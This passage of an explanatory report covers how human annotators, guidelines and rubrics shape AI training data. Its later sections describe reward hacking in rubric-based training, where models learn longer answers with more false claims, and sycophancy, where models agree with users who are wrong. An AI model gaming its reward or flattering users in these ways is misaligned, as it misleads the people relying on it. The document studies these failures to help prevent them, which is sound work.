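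All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies study participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. Still, annotator pools are often young. In *HPSv3 (2025)*, a dataset of image preferences, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage because young people know current fashions. It may be an advantage for fashion images, but a general chatbot trained on such a pool's preferences would learn little about what a 65-year-old finds clear or useful.

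Other studies find differences between some demographic groups but not others. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias (2025)* reports that Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of labelling a tweet sexist, while Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds. If half of White annotators would label a tweet sexist, about 85% of Black annotators and 32% of Latino annotators would do so. Gender and age made no significant difference, and the tweet's content mattered more than the annotator's background.

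*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs (2026)* collected about 23,000 judgments about which action was preferable in various situations, with ten annotators per situation. The choices were consistent across all recorded demographic groups. The subject matter probably explains some of the contrast. *Beyond Demographics (2025)* notes that annotators' backgrounds seem to matter most when the content concerns their own group, such as when gay annotators read homophobic remarks.

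### Why demographic categories predict individuals poorly

None of this means a lab can predict a person's labels from a demographic form. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators. The basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's labels. A second version added a component for the person's group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and a control version assigned people to groups at random.

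Adding the real groups did not significantly improve accuracy. For women, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives (2025)* describes a similar result for an earlier system, which predicted labels better than a text-only model but gained nothing from demographic information.

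A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B would flag a certain comment, and the groups are equally large. Without knowing anyone's group, the best guess is that each person will flag it, which is right 55% of the time. Knowing the group doesn't improve accuracy, because the same guess is right for 60% of A and any guess is right for half of B, which still averages 55%. But on average, 60% of a team drawn only from A will flag the comment, compared with 50% of a team drawn only from B, and hiring more people from the same group won't close that gap.

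Labs should therefore consider the make-up of the whole team when collecting opinions, especially about content that concerns a particular group. They shouldn't hire one person to represent that group, because in the example a single member of A would give the minority answer 40% of the time. Ali and colleagues also found wide disagreement within each of their groups.

Orlikowski and colleagues compared group information with a record of the person's own labels, which a recruiter doesn't have for a new applicant. They accept that group averages can be a starting point in such cases. But a short trial would soon provide better information. If a lab's lawyers rule out hiring contractors by demographic group, it can advertise more widely and send contested questions to a separate panel. Petrova and colleagues filled quotas for age, ethnicity and politics with paid study participants.

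Demographic balance matters much less for the water-contamination question from the first section. For that question, the lab needs annotators who know the chemistry, and differences in their training are more likely to affect their answers than differences in age.

### Pay, deadlines and monitoring

Selection continues after hiring. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands grew while the pay and the time allowed for each task shrank. Vendors replaced those who couldn't keep up. One writer moved to a project almost identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time.

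When pay falls, annotators with better offers tend to leave first, and in skilled work they are often the ones a lab most wants to keep. Mercor cut the pay on its Instagram project to below California's minimum wage, yet some workers in the state stayed because they needed the money.

Competition for tasks also favours fast workers. If half of a team needs 20 minutes for a task and the other half needs 60, and everyone works the same hours, the fast half produces 75% of the items. If the vendor then removes everyone who takes longer than 30 minutes, the fast half produces all of them. The slower workers may have taken longer because they looked things up.

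The complaint is common outside Mercor. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for work, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. The union campaigns on these issues and the sample is small, but the answers are consistent with Dzieza's interviews.

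Incentives change how annotators work. In *Beyond monetary incentives (2019)*, workers who labelled names in tweets took 9.7 seconds per name under ordinary conditions and 4.7 in timed contests. The faster labels were not necessarily worse, but *Counting on Consensus (2026)*, a review, concludes that strict limits on viewing time reduce performance and that paying a flat rate per item rewards speed over accuracy.

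Better pay can improve annotators' work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork (2015)* randomly assigned 1,000 workers to six payment schemes for a proofreading task. Those offered a bonus for good performance found 1.3 more typing errors on average than those offered no bonus, and an unconditional bonus also improved the work. But high pay may lower quality if workers have to compete for tasks. A worker surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP (2023)* said that extremely high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them.

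Monitoring can hide the time pressure on annotators. Mercor tracked Chris, a television writer, to the second with a program called Insightful, and time that the program classed as unproductive could be deducted from his pay. Chris began switching it off while he read instructions, and he kept working for free after he passed the target time. Mercor's records would then show his tasks taking less time than they did, and a manager who used those records to set the next target would set it too low. *Counting on Consensus* recommends basing pay on observed completion times, but this works only if annotators can record their hours honestly without losing pay.

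Fear of removal also discourages people from questioning a task. Chris saw colleagues mention in the chat that they had exceeded the target time, and the next day they were gone. Workers on Surge AI's platform may find their task list empty one morning, with no explanation. If a vendor doesn't record why it removed people, a lab can't check whether the reason was mistakes or disagreement. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions (2026)* argues that abusive conditions and a lack of influence over policies prevent data workers from fully using their expertise. An annotator who thinks a rubric is wrong but can't afford to lose the job will probably follow it anyway.

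Stress might also change annotators' preferences directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under the same strain could all start to favour a certain kind of answer. Suppose rested annotators prefer the more detailed of two answers 60% of the time and exhausted ones 45%. If exhausted annotators do two thirds of the work, the labels will be split evenly between the two answers. Checks on agreement between annotators could miss this because the strained annotators have all shifted in the same direction.

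This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what an annotator saw earlier in the day. Vendors could test it fairly cheaply by giving the same people the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

### The trade in verified accounts

Screening does little good if someone other than the screened annotator does the work. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays different rates in different countries, so a verified account from a rich country is valuable to someone in a poor one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in such accounts.

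A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for the personal details of a reporter posing as a Spanish resident, then began opening an Outlier account with the reporter's Spanish phone number. He used a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a private home in Spain. The reporter stopped when the platform asked for photo identification. The man said he obtained ten working accounts a day this way.

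Account owners and the people who do the work usually split the pay. When a reporter posing as a Romanian account owner offered workers 40% of the earnings, one replied that the owner of his Canadian account let him keep 50%. Some account sellers swindle buyers. A reporter paid $100 for an account and never received it.

The size of the trade in accounts is unknown. Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that a Business Insider investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. One Kenyan organiser complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks catch some of them.

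When an account has been traded, the lab no longer knows whose judgment it has bought. The person using the account may be competent, and one of the Kenyans said he had experience with tasks in mathematics, chemistry and biology. But the lab's records may list a Canadian chemist when a Kenyan mathematician wrote the answer, which makes any later analysis by country or profession unreliable. And if two of the three accounts that vote on an item belong to the same person, that person decides the result, while the records show agreement between independent annotators.

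When a vendor reuses interview results across projects, as Mercor does, a verified account opens several jobs at once and is therefore worth more to a buyer. Vendors can repeat short skill tests and identity checks during a project, but these add to the surveillance that annotators already resent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks in Europe. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that contributors agree to the practices, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing. Paying the same rate for the same task in every country would remove much of the reason to borrow a foreign account, but it would raise the cost of labelling.

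## Writing instructions and rubrics

Annotators who pass the screening usually learn what the developer wants from a written guideline with a few worked examples. Longer tasks often come with a rubric as well. Each of these documents leaves out part of the developer's aim, so annotators have to guess what is missing.

### From an aim to an ideal answer

The aim may itself be set out in a long document, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version may not include every detail and that its released models do not yet fully reflect the spec.

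Annotators need instructions they can apply to hundreds of items. Scale AI's *Writing Instructions* recommends reading a sample of the data first and noting the tricky cases. The guideline should start with a short summary, followed by a step-by-step workflow, rules that apply to all tasks and finally more specific rules. Reading a sample first is sensible, but a small one will probably miss the rarer problems.

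A short guideline can leave many decisions to annotators. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's judgments of answers), annotators write a prompt and rank the model's answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. The guidelines define each quality in one sentence but leave unclear whether a slightly more helpful answer should rank above a much more accurate one. Annotators have to explain such trade-offs in writing, but a lab that trains only on the rankings doesn't use the explanations. The guidelines also require correct spelling and discourage yes/no questions. These rules lead to fuller answers, but many real users misspell words and ask yes/no questions.

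Suppose a lab wants its model to help people test water without misleading them. The lab might reduce this goal to "be accurate and complete" in its guideline and list five things an answer should contain in its rubric. The chemist from the first section then writes one golden output, although several different answers could be equally good. Another chemist might have started by asking how concentrated the sample was, but a model that imitates the golden output won't learn to ask that question.

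### Leaked rules for borderline cases

Surge AI, like its competitor Scale AI, left an internal document open to anyone with the link. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes the 83-page document, last updated in July 2024, which guides contractors who train chatbots on sensitive subjects. It includes rules for individual borderline cases.

Several rules depend on how a user phrases a request. A chatbot should not tell a user how to break into an office building, but it may explain in general terms how burglars do it. It should refuse to give instructions for making a 3D-printed gun but may describe how manufacturers make guns. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but if a user asks for a joke about gay people, it may offer an inoffensive one.

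Rules like these appeal largely because they are easy to apply consistently, but the wording of a question is a poor guide to its purpose. A manager locked out of her own office would probably ask in the first person and be refused, while a burglar who asked how other people get into locked offices would get an overview. The rules limit the harm by keeping the overview general. Futurism also points out that the rule against encouraging anything illegal is difficult to apply because laws differ between countries. Annotators in Manila and Nairobi could apply the same instruction differently.

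Other rules remove whole subjects. The guidance prohibits all medical advice and requires the chatbot to refer users to a professional. Training data labelled this way would contain many medical questions but almost no useful answers. The guidance also classifies claims that AI will take over the world as unrelated to safety.

According to the introduction, most recent changes let chatbots do more, and annotators who mark an answer unsafe when they personally think it is fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Annotators can therefore use their own opinion as a reason to permit an answer, but the passage has no matching advice for those who think a permitted answer is harmful. Over thousands of items, this could make the labels more permissive than the rules.

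Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated only a year before the report, but the report does not show which released models, if any, were trained using these rules.

Longer guidelines are not necessarily better. Willison (2025), a blogger on AI, quotes a Reuters report on leaked standards, more than 200 pages long, that staff and contractors used when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to Reuters, the rules had allowed false medical information and "sensual" chats with children, so an annotator who followed them would have approved both.

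### Examples that annotators copy

Worked examples clarify a guideline, but annotators also imitate them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this instruction bias. They identified the most common wording pattern in the instructions for each of 14 datasets, mostly of questions that crowd workers had written to test language models. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples in the instructions and about 60% of the items that workers then wrote.

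In DROP, a dataset meant to test reasoning with numbers, 70% of the examples in the workers' instructions asked "how many" yards, points, touchdowns or the like, as did 62.5% of the collected questions. In QUOREF, another dataset, about 36% of the examples in the instructions asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60% of the collected questions.

Some of these matches would have occurred anyway, because "what is" and "how long" are ordinary ways to begin a question. To check this, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. For the task about the duration of events, 68% of the questions began with "how long" when the students had seen examples, and 38% when they had not. For the QUOREF task, 32% of the questions followed the common pattern with examples, and 8% without. The experiment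 was tiny, but these differences were large. The students also used about twice as many different patterns when they had no examples.

The narrowness can carry over into the trained model. On six of the datasets, the researchers trained two sizes of the language model T5 using only questions that followed the common pattern. The smaller model's F1 score was on average 8.6 points lower on test questions without the pattern than on those with it, and the larger model's was 4.4 points lower. Training on all the questions reduced the gaps to 5.2 and 1.4 points. Today's models are far larger and may be less affected. But most test questions also follow the pattern, so an overall score hides much of any remaining gap.

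No direct replication seems to exist for the long professional tasks that labs buy in 2026. *LINGO* (2023), which presents a visual tool for making instructions more varied, cites the DROP figures as motivation. There is related evidence that other parts of the instructions matter. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, researchers randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, and the version affected the models trained on the labels. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic groups label arguments in the same documents under four guidelines, and the annotations differed widely.

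More examples won't necessarily help, since workers exaggerated the pattern even in several datasets that had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random sample. Someone has to keep the pool varied, though, because a pool filled with whatever annotators submit would soon reproduce their habits.

### Whose judgment annotators should apply

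Guidelines often ask for "harmless" answers without explaining who decides what counts as harm. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can hold authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the company has agreed to respect.

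| Role | A question that fits it | How to treat a dissenting label |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Which answer best fits company policy? | As an error if the designers disagree with it |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this true? | As a sign that somebody is mistaken |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the result, to be kept in proportion |
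| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | As a vote, to be counted under a fair rule |

Suppose three of ten annotators find a joke unacceptable. If the annotators are applying the designers' judgment on their behalf, the designers can review the joke and side with the three. If the annotators are evidence of public opinion, the lab should record that 30% objected, since the label "acceptable" alone would hide this. If the annotators have the authority to decide, a majority vote might be enough, although Coyne leaves room for giving minorities more weight. If the question is instead whether a medicine's dose is correct, the number of dissenters matters less than whether one of them is a pharmacist.

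Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first category. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also tested whether job applicants agreed with them, which fits the same category. But some of their instructions asked annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator could read this as a question about company policy and another as a question about their own values. The labels would then mix answers to two different questions, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

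In Anthropic's early work, by contrast, annotators mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the researchers did not filter them by agreement. This approach suits a project that treats annotators' judgments as evidence of what people prefer, but the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack, which made those judgments less independent. Mercor's sample guidelines also mix the roles of giving evidence and applying a set standard. Their stated purpose is to learn what people prefer, but annotators have to rank by a fixed order of qualities they did not choose.

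Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality. A company can decide its chatbot's tone, so annotators can extend the company's judgment there. Experts should give evidence on medical facts, and a cross-section of the public on offensive language. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, Coyne favours giving annotators authority. That example is debatable, since the winner is a matter of fact and a public vote could lead the chatbot to withhold that fact. Coyne replies that the decision to refuse raises its own question of democratic legitimacy.

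Most existing annotator pools could not claim authority in this sense, because they are not random samples of the public and companies rarely promise to follow their decisions. If a company removes contractors who disagree with its researchers but presents the contractors' labels as the public's choice, it also obscures its own responsibility for the result. Separate procedures would cost more, and the lab would still have to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy. Coyne makes a philosophical case and calls for experiments on how much instructions change the way annotators approach their task.

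### How a rubric becomes a score

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for writing rubrics and scoring answers to questions about images. Several AI models draft a rubric for each question, and the drafts are then merged with another prompt. Each criterion comes with a reference answer and should test a single point that a judge can observe. Essential criteria have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and useful ones 1. Another model then scores the answer three times on each criterion, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and the median counts. The final score is the sum of these medians, each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

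Yu and colleagues used the rubric scores to choose preference pairs for training. This modestly raised a model's average on three visual reasoning tests, from 81.14 to 82.69. When they chose pairs by outcome instead, the average fell to 75.82.

Many rubrics also include undesirable properties, with negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula:

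score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores the minus signs when adding the weights, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

An invented rubric for the water question shows what can go wrong. The contaminant is either zinc sulphate or magnesium sulphate. Sodium hydroxide produces a white solid with both, but only the zinc solid dissolves when the chemist adds more. The short and long answers both explain this correctly, but the long one adds that the water is safe to drink if no solid forms. This is false and potentially dangerous, because a dilute salt may produce no visible solid and the test misses many other contaminants.

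| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends adding sodium hydroxide | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States that only the zinc solid dissolves in excess | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends comparison with known samples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mentions gloves and eye protection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses numbered steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The long answer scores 1.0 and the short one 0.8, because no criterion covers false reassurance. Adding one with a weight of −5 lowers the long answer to 0.67 and raises the short one to 0.87. With a weight of −1, the long answer would still win by 0.91 to 0.82. In a weighted sum, points for gloves and numbered steps can outweigh a dangerous mistake unless the penalty is larger than their combined weight.

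In training, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If the group consists of these two answers, scored with the original rubric, the long one gets +1 and the short one gets −1. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the long one, including its false reassurance.

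### Experiments on training with rubrics

When a model trains on rubric scores, the judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied both problems. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the results.

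With the weaker judge, the score used in training rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. When the model had just begun to receive credit for a criterion, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of those credits early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrong credits, the criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. Writers can prevent some of these errors by splitting such criteria, as Yu and colleagues' rule of one point per criterion requires.

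Using a stronger judge in training did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge to those of the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

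A possible reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or forbid something. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of behaviour rubric exploitation.

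This evidence doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. The panel members are also AI models, though they agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. The training rubrics came from an automated system, and experts might write better ones. But physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical test, and 76.1% of the weight there still goes to criteria that reward a response for including something.

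In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. On science questions, a stronger judge gave the model trained with half the criteria ignored an average of 57.4% late in training, compared with 50.4% for the model trained on all of them. On medical questions, the improvement was only from 28.2% to 30.1%.

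Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The ordinary science model had reached 67.5% around step 200, well above either model's final score, so stopping early would have helped more. It is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising roughly when the panel's score peaked.

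Neither method can supply a missing criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes replacing the plain weighted sum with groups of criteria that an answer must satisfy together, which would make it harder for small merits to offset a serious failure. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Other researchers add penalties for known faults, though Yang and colleagues note that these take extra work to write.

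To find the faults, a lab can ask experts to compare answers from before and after training without showing them the rubric. A chemist who read the long answer without the rubric would probably object to the claim about drinking water, and the lab could add her objection as a new criterion.

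## Collecting answers and ratings

Once annotators have their instructions, they write answers or judge answers that models have written. The work is tiring and often has a deadline, so they develop shortcuts. Nearly all annotators share many of these shortcuts, and a model can learn them as if they were part of the task.

### Habits in written examples

The best-known case is SNLI, a 2015 dataset for teaching models whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence about the photograph that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Labelling such a sentence should require the caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was not given the captions. It still labelled 67.0% of the sentences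 correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, the classifier scored 53.9%.

The clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, came from the workers' shortcuts. To write a true sentence, workers often replaced "dog" with "animal". For a false one, they used words like "nobody" or wrote that someone active was asleep. For one that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason, which made the sentence longer. Workers probably picked up some of these shortcuts from the instructions, where the worked example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

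This mix of sentences makes the SNLI task look easier than it is, even though it doesn't make any single sentence wrong. The best of three more capable models scored 93.4% on the test sentences that the caption-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and 72.7% on the rest. Deleting the easy sentences doesn't fully solve the problem. If a lab removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

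Some habits are particular to one annotator. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets, including OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Only 84 people wrote its 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. A model could recognise that person's questions quite reliably from the text alone. When a model was tested on questions by five annotators whose work was kept out of training, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

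In the other two datasets, accuracy dropped in about half of these tests. To check whether the excluded annotators had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of each prolific annotator's questions into the training set. In OpenBookQA and one other dataset, accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, because the model had needed to learn how the person wrote.

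These studies are old, and it is unclear how much of the problem remains in newly written data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds that "not" and "nobody" give away labels in SNLI, but SNLI's sentences date from 2015. Parmar and colleagues' small experiment with students, described in the previous section, is better evidence that people still copy patterns. Replacing the writers with a language model doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could label model-written sentences without the context. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also worked better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so language models may share patterns. An annotator who secretly drafts answers with a chatbot would bring those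 patterns into the data.

No public study seems to have repeated these tests on the long expert answers that labs buy in 2026. These answers have no three-way label for their wording to reveal, but a model trained on the work of a few dozen experts could easily pick up one prolific writer's way of structuring a report. A lab can check for this, as Geva and colleagues advise, by testing the model on items from people who wrote none of its training data.

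### How a slight preference becomes a reward

Annotators' habits in judging answers affect the language model through the reward model's scores. The formula in the first section, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, is the Bradley-Terry model, named after Bradley and Terry, who published a paper on paired comparisons in 1952. Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators compare two kinds of answer many times and choose the first in a share P of cases, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(P / (1 − P)).

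Suppose annotators judge quality well but slightly prefer longer answers, with each doubling in length worth 0.2 points. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, they choose the longer one 55% of the time. In 10,000 such comparisons, the longer answer wins about 5,500, and the fitted difference is ln(5,500 / 4,500), or 0.2. The reward model therefore gives points for length. Buying a million comparisons would make the estimate of 0.2 more precise but would not remove the bias.

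The next stage of training enlarges the effect. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, and β is the strength of that penalty. At the theoretical optimum, the probability of an answer is proportional to

starting probability × e^(r(x, a) / β)

The table assumes that β is 0.1, that the model chooses between only two equally good answers, and that it was equally likely to give either before training.

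| Length of the longer answer | Annotators who choose it | Extra reward | Trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the shorter | 55% | 0.2 | 88% |
| Four times | 60% | 0.4 | 98% |
| Eight times | 65% | 0.6 | 99.8% |

A bias that is barely visible in the labels can become strong in the model, even though real training usually stops before the optimum and annotators presumably stop preferring longer answers at some point. Length can also outweigh quality. When two answers are equally long, annotators prefer one that is 0.5 points better 62% of the time, but a worse answer gets a higher score if it is eight times as long.

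### Length

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers assessed work by Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had told the model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. Because the better answers were usually longer, the researchers regenerated the worse answer in some pairs to make it the longer one, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs.

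Length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, the lawyers must have chosen the worse answer slightly more than half the time when it was longer.

Some of this may be sound judgment, because a thorough legal memo needs more words to cover more exceptions. But it complicates the study's main finding, that comparing answers recovers the intended order of quality better than scoring them against a rubric and takes less than half the time. The lawyers may have been faster at comparing partly because length is easy to see.

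The length gap between chosen and rejected answers varies between datasets. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were less than 2% longer on average (956 characters against 940). In the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were consistently longer, and answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on the qualities that matter most for safety. Replacing human raters with a model may not help. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI models judging medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.3 places on one set of questions and by up to 3 places in longer conversations.

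### Confidence and other substitutes for checking

Checking facts takes effort, so annotators look for easier signs that an answer is right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which contractors compared summaries. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Models trained on these comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators had treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

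A confident tone can work the same way. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked specific errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

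The researchers' own labels are not fully independent evidence, because they designed the experiment. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with quality scores (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more confident. A newer design, used in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), changes one property of an answer and compares how much the change sways people and reward models. This gives clearer evidence of cause, although people may notice an isolated change more than they would in ordinary work.

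Asking annotators about each kind of error separately helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rated the irrelevant answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be true. A bad first impression seems to have affected their ratings of specific errors. Labs often use such mismatched answers to catch careless annotators, but in this study the annotators who passed were still biased.

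### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and used the comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Annotators favoured both truthful answers and answers that agreed with the user. Agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%.

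In a second test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they did not hold the false beliefs themselves, flattery cannot explain why they sometimes chose the agreeable reply. They also could not look anything up, so it is more likely that they could not tell which reply was true. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

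A re-examination by researchers at Meta suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker than it appeared. Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was.

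| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, false claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining they had asked | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the source of Sharma and colleagues' pairs, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim. Much of the preference for agreement there was a preference for correct answers. Chatbot Arena looks worse. Its users favoured agreement most strongly in some of the cases where they were wrong, perhaps because they were judging replies to their own claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. But the three datasets also differ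 in their prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

A reward model can learn to favour sycophantic answers even when raters reward agreement only with users who are right. If most users' claims in the data are true, agreement predicts a good answer, and the reward model may also score it highly when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking each kind of claim separately and giving more weight to cases where the user needs correcting. Earlier training stages probably contributed to sycophancy too, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it began training on reward scores.

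### Familiar wording

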